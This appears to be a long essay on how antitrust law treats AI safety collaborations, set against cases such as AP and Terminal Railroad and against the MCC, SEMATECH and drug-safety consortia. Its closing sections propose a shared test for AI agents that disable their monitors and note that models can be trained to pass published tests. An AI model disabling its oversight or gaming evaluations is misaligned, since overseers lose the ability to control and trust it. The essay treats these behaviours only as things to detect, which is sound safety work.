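An earlier case went further because the excluded companies had no alternative. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), fourteen railways owned a company that controlled both railway bridges at St. Louis, the rail ferry and the tracks leading to them. Other railways could not cross the river or reach the city's businesses without using this property, yet any one of the fourteen could veto a new co-owner. The U.S. Supreme Court said railways could ordinarily build terminals for their own exclusive use, because an excluded company could build its own. At St. Louis, the river, the hills and the cost made that impossible. The Court ordered the owners to admit any railway as a co-owner on reasonable terms, and to let railways that did not want to join use the terminals on terms as close as possible to the owners' own. If the parties could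 not agree on such a plan, the combination would have to be broken up.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) shows that an ordinary group has considerable freedom to exclude members. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers expelled one of them, Pacific, without notice, explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices as members, but it lost a yearly rebate, most recently worth about $10,000. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to condemn the expulsion under the per se rule. It reasoned that cooperatives need rules to work well, and that expelling a member seldom harms competition unless the group has "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". The lack of a hearing did not matter, because antitrust law does not require joint ventures to follow any particular procedure.

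The Court left Pacific an argument under the rule of reason. Pacific claimed that the other members expelled it to punish it for running its own wholesale business, and that their official reason, an unreported change of ownership, was a pretext. If the expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes, a court might infer that the members wanted to hurt a competitor.

A developer that wanted per se treatment would therefore have to show that the venture had market power or exclusive control of something developers need. Without that, it would have to prove harm to competition in general, not just to itself. A venture with such power or control faces the most risk if it cannot explain how refusing to admit a developer helps its work. A convincing explanation would probably keep the case under the rule of reason, though the court could still ask whether a less restrictive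 admission rule would have been enough.

A duty to admit everyone would remove much of the reason for joint research. Labs would be less willing to pay for a project if competitors could wait for it to succeed and then join. Members also need to be able to refuse an applicant that leaks secrets. Unlike the railways at St. Louis, an excluded lab can often find other partners or do the work alone.

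### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists criteria for capability, safety and commitment. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of these models, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, support outside evaluations, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

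The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer could therefore meet this capability test in November 2026 with a model that trailed the newest ones, provided it beat every model in wide use since November 2025.

None of the criteria concerns whether an applicant competes with a member, so as written they resemble the rules AP could adopt after the decree. The risk is in how the Forum applies them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so competitors oversee the body that an applicant wants to join. A phrase like "a proven commitment to AI safety" is broad enough that they could use it to refuse a company they would rather not help. The Forum could reduce this risk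 by declaring, as AP had to, that it will ignore how admitting an applicant would affect members' business. Written reasons from a panel independent of the members would also help it answer a claim of pretext.

Much of what the Frontier Model Forum produces is open to outsiders. It publishes technical reports, and a fund that it now manages has paid for research by others. One grant funded a test of 322 virology questions that is now available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. But under the March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms may take part in exchanges about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have since shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

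A collection of jailbreaks is useful but hard to call essential to competition. Developers can find many jailbreaks themselves and read about others, including several that Anthropic published and the Forum pointed out to other members. That could change if large customers began to require membership, or if the collection grew so large that no outsider could match it. It would also matter if the agreement stopped a member from warning an outsider about a flaw the member had found alone. AP's bylaws were so effective because they kept outsiders from getting news from either the agency or its member newspapers. The Forum's plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, would lower the risk.

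### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing raises a harder question because its partners received a model that, by Anthropic's account, was far better than any other in existence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, which would bring the total to around 200, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says the new group included power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers.

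Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket soon after the launch, argued that the project could be an illegal joint refusal to deal, and possibly illegal per se. Google could use the model to secure its browser while companies with competing products had to wait. CrowdStrike, a large security company, had access that smaller security firms lacked. By the time everyone could use the model, customers might already consider the partners' products safer. Singh also found the selection criteria unclear, since Meta and Oracle were missing. Singh added that AI companies had exaggerated danger before. OpenAI held back GPT-2, but its eventual release did not cause the large-scale harm the company had warned of.

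Anthropic later explained its choice of partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most partners, could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must also meet security requirements before getting access. These reasons fit the project's purpose. Attackers could use the model too, so every additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse, and early repairs do the most good in software that many people depend on. The ten thousand vulnerabilities suggest the danger is real, although the count is Anthropic's own. But the criterion is too loose for a rejected company to check the decision. Meta would presumably have qualified in April, since its products have far more than 100 million users.

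Singh treats the project as plainly concerted action, and Anthropic does have an agreement with each partner. But AP's members voted on whether to admit their own competitors, whereas Anthropic appears to choose the partners itself, and a single lab rarely breaks antitrust law by refusing access. A court would probably judge Anthropic's contracts with its partners under the rule of reason. The project would look more like AP if CrowdStrike could veto a smaller security firm's admission, or if the partners had asked Anthropic to keep the group small, but there is no public evidence of either.

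A plaintiff might also ask whether Anthropic favoured its investors when choosing partners. Amazon, one of the partners, added $16.8 billion to its first-quarter earnings from its stake in Anthropic, according to AI Central. But Apple is also a partner and does not appear to have invested in Anthropic, so investment is unlikely to have been the only basis for selection.

Anthropic adopted a narrower measure in May, when it changed its terms to let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, according to Quartz (2026). This helps outsiders who use the same software as a partner, but not a company whose private code has not been examined by anyone with access to the model. Anthropic could scan that company's code itself and share the results without giving the company the model.

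Singh suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which could limit how long the exclusivity lasts and stop partners from using the model to improve their products in other ways. The department issued several such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A time limit would be useful. Anthropic said in May that it planned to release models of this class to all its customers, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows it still limited the later Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations.

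### Three applicants

Suppose a lab with 60 employees builds a model capable enough for the Forum, but has published no safety guidelines and has never let outsiders test its work. Without the Forum's warnings, the lab might take weeks to discover a jailbreak that members have already fixed. It could lose some customers but could still sell its model, so the damage would probably be modest.

The Forum has good reason to ask how the lab would handle dangerous information, although a new company cannot show years of good conduct. Most of the safety criteria require documents and procedures, which the lab could prepare in a few months, and the Forum could then admit it provisionally. The three-year financial commitment may be harder to meet. The Forum reports operating revenue of $3 million for 2025. If six members had paid equal shares of that amount, each would have paid $500,000, or $1.5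 million over three years at the same rate.

Charging a new member a fair share of the costs is easier to defend than AP's entry charge, which the lower court found was designed to compensate existing members for facing a stronger competitor. A lower fee for small labs, or a licence to receive warnings without full membership, would exclude fewer companies and still protect the Forum's budget.

An open-weight developer lets anyone download its models' weights. Suppose one also does its safety training in public, with volunteers, so that fixing a jailbreak would reveal the jailbreak. The developer could not promise secrecy, so the members could reasonably refuse to tell it about flaws they have not yet fixed. Exclusion might hurt this developer more than the small lab, because it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded and so needs warnings before release. If the members mostly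 sold closed models, a court would want to know whether they excluded the developer to protect secrets or to weaken a free alternative.

A secrecy rule that applied to everyone would be much easier to defend than a ban on open-weight developers, because a company can publish its own weights and still keep a rival's jailbreak confidential. Meta has published the weights of many of its models and sits on the Forum's board.

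Publishing flaws after members have fixed them would give the developer much of what it needs, but would be dangerous when the attacks still work on downloaded models. The developer could not comply with a licence that required secrecy. The Forum could instead test the developer's next model before release and report which kinds of attack succeeded, without sharing the prompts.

Members would have reason to be cautious about admitting a Chinese lab even if it met the Forum's technical definition and published good safety guidelines, because they exchange information about possible attackers, and American labs have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. For Glasswing, the US government may decide whether such a lab gets access. It placed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the government approved. A lab that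 refuses access because the law requires it to refuse has not made an agreement with its competitors.

When the law lets members choose whom to admit, they would do better to judge applicants by their security than by their nationality. MLCommons, which has an open membership policy, has admitted Huawei. But an excluded Chinese lab would have trouble winning a lawsuit, because it would have to show harm to competition in trade that American law covers, such as American customers losing a cheaper model. A lab able to build a frontier model can probably run its own safety tests without the venture, which would make that harm harder to show.

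Publishing safety research would be a better way to share it with a Chinese lab than licensing it, because American companies could not easily check how the lab used confidential material. The Forum could publish general test methods and warnings without naming suspected attackers or describing unrepaired flaws. Members would also have a safety reason to publish, since a dangerous model can harm their customers no matter which company built it.

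### When a venture admits everyone

Admitting all three applicants could also harm competition by leaving nobody outside the venture to do independent research. Under the withdrawn 2000 Guidelines, a venture that admitted too many of the organisations able to do the same research could lose the protection of the research safety zone.

The lower court found that AP's refusal to serve non-members had to some extent fostered the growth of other news agencies, presumably because newspapers that could not get AP's reports bought from its competitors. If AP had admitted everyone from the start, agencies such as United Press might have had fewer customers. Roberts thought the finding too vague to rely on, and the courts still held the bylaws unlawful because they singled out members' competitors.

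*Terminal Railroad* suggests a way to admit more companies without ending all rivalry. The fourteen owners had promised to send all their river-crossing traffic through the joint terminals forever, which would have left a new crossing with few customers. The Supreme Court ordered them to drop that promise and admit other railways. A safety venture can likewise leave each member free to run its own tests or join a competing project. That freedom may not be enough to preserve rivalry, since a lab that receives good results from a joint institute may see little reason to pay for its own research.

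The right size for a venture depends on what it produces. Warnings about jailbreaks become more useful as more developers contribute and receive them, and a second exchange would mostly duplicate the first. A project on an unsolved problem, such as how to detect deception, benefits from competition between approaches. Two ventures of three labs each might therefore discover more than one venture of six, even if each kept its unfinished work from the other. Antitrust law allows both ventures, provided that neither controls something essential to other developers.

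## What MCC and SEMATECH show

Two American consortia founded in the 1980s let direct competitors do research together for more than a decade. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) helped bring about the statute that became the NCRPA. SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, provides the best evidence of how joint research affects members' research spending.

### MCC and the 1984 statute

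William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, created MCC in 1982 as an American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large programme to build a new kind of computer by 1991. Several major computer and semiconductor companies paid for MCC, and Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, ran it. In 1983 it chose Austin, Texas, as its base.

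MCC was already setting itself up in 1983 and the Justice Department did not stop it, so it is an exaggeration to say that such ventures were illegal until Congress passed the 1984 Act. But MCC's founders had no guarantee that a court would apply the rule of reason, and they risked treble damages if they lost. Those risks did not keep MCC, which was large and well connected, from starting, though they may have discouraged smaller ventures that nobody heard about. MCC's example helped persuade Congress to reduce both risks. The company filed its notification on 21 December 1984, about two months after the Act passed, and the Department of Justice published it in January.

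MCC's main programmes in the 1980s covered chip packaging, software engineering, computer-aided design and advanced computer architectures, which included artificial intelligence. MCC was reportedly the largest customer of both Symbolics and Lisp Machines, two companies that built computers for AI research. Members also got services that outsiders did not, such as reports on how electronic products were made, which MCC produced by taking the products apart. A company that later split off from MCC sold such reports commercially.

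For many years MCC took no government money, so it depended on its members, and many of the early ones were mainframe makers that struggled in the 1980s. It later attracted a wider range of companies, but some of those left too. A September 1996 Department of Justice notice records the departure of Olin, Teledyne and an environmental research firm. The board voted to dissolve MCC in June 2000. Fourteen companies had grown out of it, so its research had some commercial value, but that does not show whether the members did more research together than they would have done separately.

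### How SEMATECH worked

American chip makers set up SEMATECH in August 1987, after losing much of the world market to Japanese competitors. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) lists 14 founding members, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang) counts 13 members in 1987 and 14 in 1988. The Defense Department paid just under half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million, because a panel of its advisers had warned that the industry's decline could threaten national security.

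SEMATECH's bylaws barred it from selling chips, and it did not design or produce them. Members could do whatever research they liked outside it and could leave on two years' notice. These rules kept the venture away from its members' prices and output, where a court would be most likely to find harm. Staffing carried more risk of spillover, because about 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months before returning to competing companies. In a survey by the General Accounting Office, the federal audit agency, several executives said that this personal contact was the easiest way to pass on what SEMATECH had learned.

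SEMATECH began by buying manufacturing equipment, experimenting with it and teaching members what it had learned. One early goal was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, so that more circuits would fit. From about 1990 it moved towards paying American equipment makers to develop better machines. It devoted about $130 million of its $233 million budget to projects with those companies in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. The equipment makers' own association held a seat on SEMATECH's board.

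LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing ways to make more advanced chips, the original programme they had joined for, and was giving money to equipment companies instead.

### Complaints from smaller chip makers

Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% of them, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Irwin and Klenow add that small members might have had little influence over the research anyway.

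Companies that stayed out also had to wait for SEMATECH's technology. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. The delays were meant to stop outsiders from benefiting without paying, but they also held back competitors that could not afford to join. Equipment makers objected to the sales restriction because they lost customers.

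SEMATECH suspended the one-year ban in late 1991 and later dropped the two-year licensing rule. Members kept the right to buy the new machines first, which could still put them six to nine months ahead. The fee schedule had not changed when Irwin and Klenow wrote.

SEMATECH also excluded foreign-owned companies. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese chip maker with American operations. Irwin and Klenow identify the company as Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang identify it as NEC. SEMATECH began a project with foreign companies in 1995, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, with foreign members. A university absorbed it in 2015.

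### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other American companies. They used annual accounts from 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, and controlled for each firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide conditions. The sample was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors, so it included only six of the 14 members.

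After SEMATECH opened, its members' average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales, while the average for non-members rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After the adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership had lowered research spending by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. Taking 1.4% as typical, they calculated that the members in their sample would have spent about $300 million more on research in 1991 without SEMATECH.

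The method can only show how members differed from non-members. If non-members spent more because they feared falling behind, the gap would widen even if no member had cut its spending. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that joined may already have been heading for slower growth in research. Irwin and Klenow surveyed all 14 members, and five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient.

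Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious mistakes. The published table swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01. After these corrections, the analysis that counts every firm equally shows almost no effect, while the one that gives larger firms more weight still shows a fall of about 1.5 points. The $300 million figure therefore depends on giving larger firms more weight, which is reasonable for estimating total spending.

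Flamm and Wang also found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. They added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates were still imprecise and changed depending on which companies and years they included. They concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' research spending somewhat, which is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence supports.

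### Less duplication or less effort

A fall in spending can be good or bad for customers. Suppose 14 chip makers each spend $5 million a year testing the same new machine. If a consortium tests it once for $5 million and shares the results, the industry saves $65 million without losing any information. Now suppose each company had been spending its $5 million on a different way to etch finer lines, and the consortium pursues only one of them. The industry again saves $65 million, and each company's accounts look the same as in the first case, but the industry has given up 13 other attempts.

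Irwin and Klenow favour the first explanation, and a simplified version of SEMATECH shows why it is plausible. If 14 equal members each contribute 1% of their sales and the government matches every dollar, the consortium can spend 28% of one member's sales. If each consortium dollar is worth θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut that research by 28θ% of sales and still know as much as before. Including its 1% contribution, the member's total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

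A fall of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.09, meaning that each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about nine cents of research at every member. Each member would have paid less than four cents of that dollar, so even a modest benefit from sharing could explain the whole fall. But the calculation assumes that members' useful research stayed the same, which a critic would dispute.

Other measures are inconclusive. Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates varied too much to show any effect. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with non-members, far more than the estimated saving on research could explain. That increase could reflect greater efficiency or weaker competition, and these estimates are much less precise than those for research spending.

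Sharing can even increase research. Flamm and Wang describe companies that must each complete the same preliminary work before starting their own projects. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, each of two companies would spend another $30 million on its own project, and each finished product would bring in $80 million. Neither company would start alone, because it would spend $90 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million in total and both go ahead.

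### More favourable assessments

Most SEMATECH members told the General Accounting Office that they were generally satisfied with the consortium. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. The agency concluded in 1992 that SEMATECH had shown a consortium of this kind can help improve an industry's technology.

American chip makers recovered after 1987, but SEMATECH was not the only possible cause. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips to microprocessors.

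Flamm and Wang describe an unpublished dissertation by John Horrigan that looked at share prices when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, gained strongly, while companies that only made them gained little. Some non-members seemed to benefit too, which suggests the knowledge spread beyond the consortium.

SEMATECH's members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is the most convincing sign that it was useful to them. But members would also pay for a venture that protected them from competition, so a court would want separate evidence that customers had benefited.

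### What an AI safety consortium would share

SEMATECH's members valued its work on testing equipment, designing factories and controlling defects. AI labs would share ways to find and fix flaws in models. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes, lists data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) among the problems that developers might report to each other. Labs probably duplicate much of this work, since several may investigate the same attack.

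Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, estimated that most knowledge about producing semiconductors stays within the company that develops it, though a significant fraction leaks out. There is no such estimate for AI safety.

SEMATECH's members shared better ways to make chips and then competed with chips of their own design, so the joint work stayed somewhat separate from their products. A shared test for AI models would be similarly separate from the labs' products, but a shared training method would not. The labs could copy SEMATECH's later approach and pay independent companies to build testing tools that any developer can buy. The tools would need to be on sale to everyone from the start, without SEMATECH's one-year delay.

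SEMATECH also faced more outside competition than a consortium of the leading labs would, though less than the sample of 71 firms suggests. Flamm and Wang classify only 11 of those firms as chip makers with a broad range of products, and six of the 11 were SEMATECH members. But Japanese companies were also competing hard for the same customers. If all the leading American labs joined one safety venture, the outside competition might come mainly from Chinese developers and smaller companies, so a court would have more reason to ask whether each member was still doing its own research.

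### The NIST consortium

The closest present-day comparison that involves government is a consortium run by NIST. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, data, products or models to join. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with the agency. They were to develop guidelines, test environments and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and methods for red-teaming.

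On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its research goals, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). The consortium still covers evaluation methods, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks, but now also covers agriculture, energy and healthcare. Existing members did not have to reapply, though NIST could ask them to amend their agreements. New applicants could join for free. The first review of applications was due to begin by late July, and later reviews would probably take place twice a year.

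Open admission and free membership avoid the two main complaints about SEMATECH. Smaller developers still have to provide staff, but they don't have to pay a $1 million fee. NIST also promised in 2023 that the work would be open and transparent. That openness suits public benchmarks better than research on the private reasoning of unreleased models. For national-security research, NIST can set up separate groups and decide who takes part, so some of the work may be much less open.

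A public agency can keep minutes, publish results and make it harder for the largest companies to set the agenda. Government money alone does not guarantee this, since SEMATECH's fees and early access rules favoured large members even though taxpayers covered nearly half its budget.

### Where the analogy fails

SEMATECH's engineers could measure the width of a line on a chip or the share of chips that worked. Safety researchers can count the flaws they find and fix, but not the disasters they prevent. Irwin and Klenow had data only on members' total research budgets, so they could not tell what kind of work SEMATECH's members had given up. Labs could make a later assessment easier by recording, before they start a joint project, how much each spends on safety research and which methods each is pursuing.

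Chip makers also had a stronger commercial reason to do their research than AI labs have to do safety research. Better production lowered chip makers' costs and helped them win back customers, whereas much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who never buy a model. A safety consortium might therefore need public money for longer than SEMATECH did.

MCC and SEMATECH differ most from the proposals to slow AI development, because both were meant to help American companies bring better technology to market and catch up with Japan. SEMATECH did not make chips or restrict its members' own research, and nothing in either consortium's record suggests that members agreed to hold back products. Their history supports joint laboratories and shared testing, but it is not a precedent for a coordinated pause.

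## What drug-safety consortia show

Drug companies compete to discover and sell medicines, but since the 2000s many of them have developed safety tests together. They call this precompetitive research, meaning that rivals share research on tools or knowledge and then compete with the products they build on it. Two of their consortia are useful models for AI labs. One validates tests for toxic side effects, and the other looks for genes that put patients at risk.

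### What counts as precompetitive

Contreras and Vertinsky's *Pre-Competition* (2016) found no single accepted definition of "precompetitive" research. Most companies and officials use the word for work that is not tied to one product and helps the whole industry. Some also expect the results to be made public. The Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) records that the range of work considered precompetitive had been widening and differed between companies. In 2014, ten drug companies joined the National Institutes of Health and patient groups in a $234 million search for drug targets, the molecules in the body that a drug might act on. Companies had previously kept much of that work secret.

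Toxicity tests fit the definition well. A test for kidney damage works on any company's drug, and every company has the same problem to solve. Between 1976 and 2007, 28 drugs were withdrawn from the US market over safety concerns. Keeping a test secret also limits its usefulness, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, has to trust the results. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010) describes the aim as agreement between the companies that use a test and the regulator that accepts it. A drug candidate is different because a company expects to patent it and profit from it alone. A rival that learned of it early could copy the approach or change its own plans.

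Contreras and Vertinsky point out that toolmakers compete intensely over things that drug companies call precompetitive. Similarly, if AI labs gave away a jointly built safety test, they might take business from companies that sell evaluations.

The label "pre-competitive" has no legal force. Contreras and Vertinsky found no US antitrust statute, court decision or agency guidance that recognises it. When the drug makers Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz planned to merge in 1996, nobody yet sold a gene therapy, but the Federal Trade Commission worried that the merged company would refuse to license its gene therapy patents and required it to license them to a competitor.

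### The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) is a non-profit that the FDA set up to help drug companies work together. C-Path's *FDA Release* announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), in which five large companies would share safety tests they had developed in-house. C-Path runs its consortia under a legal agreement. A coordinating committee plans the work, and working groups exchange methods and results before submitting them to regulators. Companies pay fees towards the research, and C-Path also receives public and charitable grants.

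PSTC's kidney group wanted to improve on the blood tests for creatinine and urea nitrogen, which were about a century old and missed subtle injuries. According to Woosley, the group considered 23 new biomarkers (measurable signs of what is happening in the body). Seven had good enough data to submit.

The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) describes the evidence, which came from 43 rat studies lasting up to three weeks. Merck ran 20, Novartis 19 and the FDA four. Researchers gave the rats substances known to damage kidneys, and the two companies also tested substances that do not. All three organisations tested cisplatin, a cancer drug, and gentamicin, an antibiotic. They compared the markers in the rats' urine with what pathologists saw in kidney tissue under a microscope.

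The table shows results from Novartis's 739 rats. Each score is roughly the chance that a rat with kidney damage has a worse reading than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Part of the kidney | Older blood tests | New urine markers |
|---|---|---|
| Tubules (135 rats with damage) | Creatinine 0.72, urea nitrogen 0.75 | KIM-1 0.89, clusterin 0.85 |
| Glomeruli, the kidney's filters (41 rats with damage) | Creatinine 0.55, urea nitrogen 0.74 | Total protein 0.86, β2-microglobulin 0.89, cystatin C 0.90 |

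The companies did less cross-testing than the size of the consortium suggests. *Renal biomarker qualification submission* (Dieterle, Sistare and Goodsaid, 2010), the consortium's own account, has co-authors employed by at least a dozen competing drug companies. But only one marker, KIM-1, was studied at Merck, Novartis and the FDA, and the data on each of the other six came from a single company. The European Medicines Agency also noted that much of the data was retrospective and that pathologists had scored only one section of one kidney per rat.

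Besides approving the final result, the regulators asked questions about the statistics, pointed out gaps in the data and held joint video conferences with the consortium. In April 2008, the FDA accepted all seven markers for voluntary use in rat studies alongside the older tests, but not for routine monitoring of patients (*Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, 2008). Its European counterpart reached much the same conclusion, and Japan's regulator also accepted the markers, according to *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children*.

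Regulators were slow to accept the markers for use in people. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* reports that they added another marker, NGAL, to the list for animal studies in 2016. In 2018, the FDA accepted a panel of six markers for detecting kidney injury in healthy volunteers in the first phase of human trials. Even a good marker misses some injuries. In studies of heart surgery patients summarised in *Oxidative Stress-Driven Mechanisms and Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, KIM-1 detected more than 90% of kidney injuries two to six hours after the operation but about 74% at 12 hours.

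### Secrets, patents and the neutral data holder

The kidney group could test its markers on established drugs, so it had less need to reveal what its members were developing. *Legal Considerations, Challenges and Solutions for Data Collaboration in the Pre-Competitive Setting* (Dayanim, Liwski and colleagues, 2017) describes C-Path's more elaborate system for the clinical trial data it holds for competing companies. C-Path can hide the names of the company, study and drug. A company can choose to share only the results from patients who did not receive its drug, or to delay access until a regulator has ruled on the drug. Outside users must agree not to patent what they create with the data.

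PSTC's patent rule was looser. Members could patent tests they developed through the consortium but had to give other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. This protects members from one another's patents, but an outsider might still have to pay to use a test that regulators had accepted.

A neutral data holder can keep one company's trial results from another, but it cannot control what the companies' employees say to each other. The rules that Dayanim and colleagues describe cover data handling, so a consortium also needs rules for its meetings.

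### The International Serious Adverse Event Consortium

The International Serious Adverse Event Consortium (iSAEC) looked for genetic causes of severe reactions to drugs that most people tolerate. These reactions are rare and scattered around the world, so one company may never see enough cases to find a cause. Six drug companies backed iSAEC when it started as a non-profit corporation in 2007. Three more later joined, along with the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The FDA advises and observes but is not a formal member.

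Researchers collect DNA from patients who have had a drug reaction and look for genetic variants that are unusually common among those patients. One iSAEC-funded study, *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine‐Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*, found genetic risks common to different allergic-type reactions to carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. Its acknowledgements list support for collections of liver-injury cases in Britain, the United States and Spain, which shows how widely researchers had to look for patients.

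iSAEC releases its results to the public and bars members from patenting the genetic links it finds. It also applies for patents itself, waits for the patent office to publish the applications, then abandons them. The published applications help patent examiners reject anyone else who claims the same discovery. Members may still patent drugs or diagnostic tests that build on the results.

iSAEC has clearer antitrust safeguards than the ones C-Path describes. Contreras and Vertinsky report that it has made filings under the NCRPA and has an antitrust policy that forbids members to exchange competitive information. A lawyer takes part in every board meeting. Each voting member has a seat on the board, but the chairman and chief executive is independent. Contreras was iSAEC's lawyer, so he knew its rules well but was not a neutral judge of them.

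Releasing results openly keeps outsiders from falling behind, but requiring members to share can also harm competition. Contreras and Vertinsky describe a hypothetical Alzheimer's project that anyone may join by sharing all relevant data and licensing patents to the other members for free. Large companies might readily accept these terms, but a small company could lose its only advantage. An AI start-up with an unusually good way to detect deception would have the same problem, so a safety consortium should let it use the shared results without giving up its own method.

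### A shared test for dangerous AI behaviour

Five labs could use a similar design to validate a test for whether an AI agent will disable the software that monitors it. The most reliable method might be to run the agent on hundreds of long tasks in a sealed environment and count how often it disables the software. That is slow and expensive, like examining kidney tissue, so the labs would want a one-hour test that predicts the result.

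A non-profit would prepare 100 versions of freely available models, training 40 of them to disable monitors under certain conditions. It would confirm the behaviour with the long tasks and keep the list of faulty models secret. Each lab would submit its best short test, and at least two other labs would run it without knowing which models were faulty. The labs would then try the leading tests on their own retired models and send the non-profit only the scores. No lab would have to show a rival an unreleased model.

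Suppose the best test catches 32 of the 40 faulty models and wrongly flags 3 of the other 60. Faults may be much rarer in practice. If 10 of 1,000 models were faulty, the same test would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 50 others. A lab should therefore treat a bad score as a reason to run the longer tests, and the project should publish these error rates with the method.

The labs could add most of iSAEC's safeguards, including an independent head, a lawyer at meetings and a ban on discussing prices and launches. Contreras and Vertinsky also recommend limiting how long a project lasts, and most of the drug collaborations they reviewed planned projects of five years or less. The labs should file notice of the project under the NCRPA and let each member decide whether to use the test and how to respond to the result. The FDA also let drug companies choose whether to use the kidney markers, and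 the companies could validate the markers without agreeing on which drugs to develop.

### How AI differs from drugs

A drug company has good reason to use a kidney marker that the FDA accepts, because the FDA will consider the results when the company applies to start human trials. AI developers face no general requirement to get federal approval before releasing a model. NIST could help validate a safety test, but a developer could ignore the test. The labs might then be tempted to enforce it themselves by promising one another not to release a model that fails, which would carry the same legal risk as a coordinated pause. Individual customers could instead ask for the results, or Congress could require the test.

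AI also changes faster than kidney biology. PSTC made its first submission in June 2007 and won acceptance for animal studies ten months later, but acceptance of the panel for healthy volunteers took another decade. An AI project on that schedule would have to revalidate its test for each major generation of models and give every approval an expiry date.

Developers can also train a model to pass a published test, which drug companies cannot do with rats. The non-profit could therefore keep some tasks secret and run them for any developer, including non-members, on the same terms.

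Secrecy is harder in AI because few companies build frontier models. Woosley counted 28 major drug companies in C-Path's consortia, so removing a company's name from its data may be enough to hide the source. In a group of five labs, members could often guess whose model produced a score, and scores on some safety tests reveal a model's general capability. Using retired models reduces this problem, much as using established drugs did for the kidney group, but a test that works on an old model may fail on a new one.

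Checking whether a safety test is right is also much harder for AI than for drugs. Pathologists can look at a rat's kidney and grade the damage, but AI researchers have no agreed equivalent for deception or harmful intent. Researchers can train models to misbehave to create known cases, but a test might find those planted faults and miss ones that arise naturally. The labs would do better to start with behaviour they can observe directly, such as whether an agent switched off its monitor, and leave the agent's intent for separate research.
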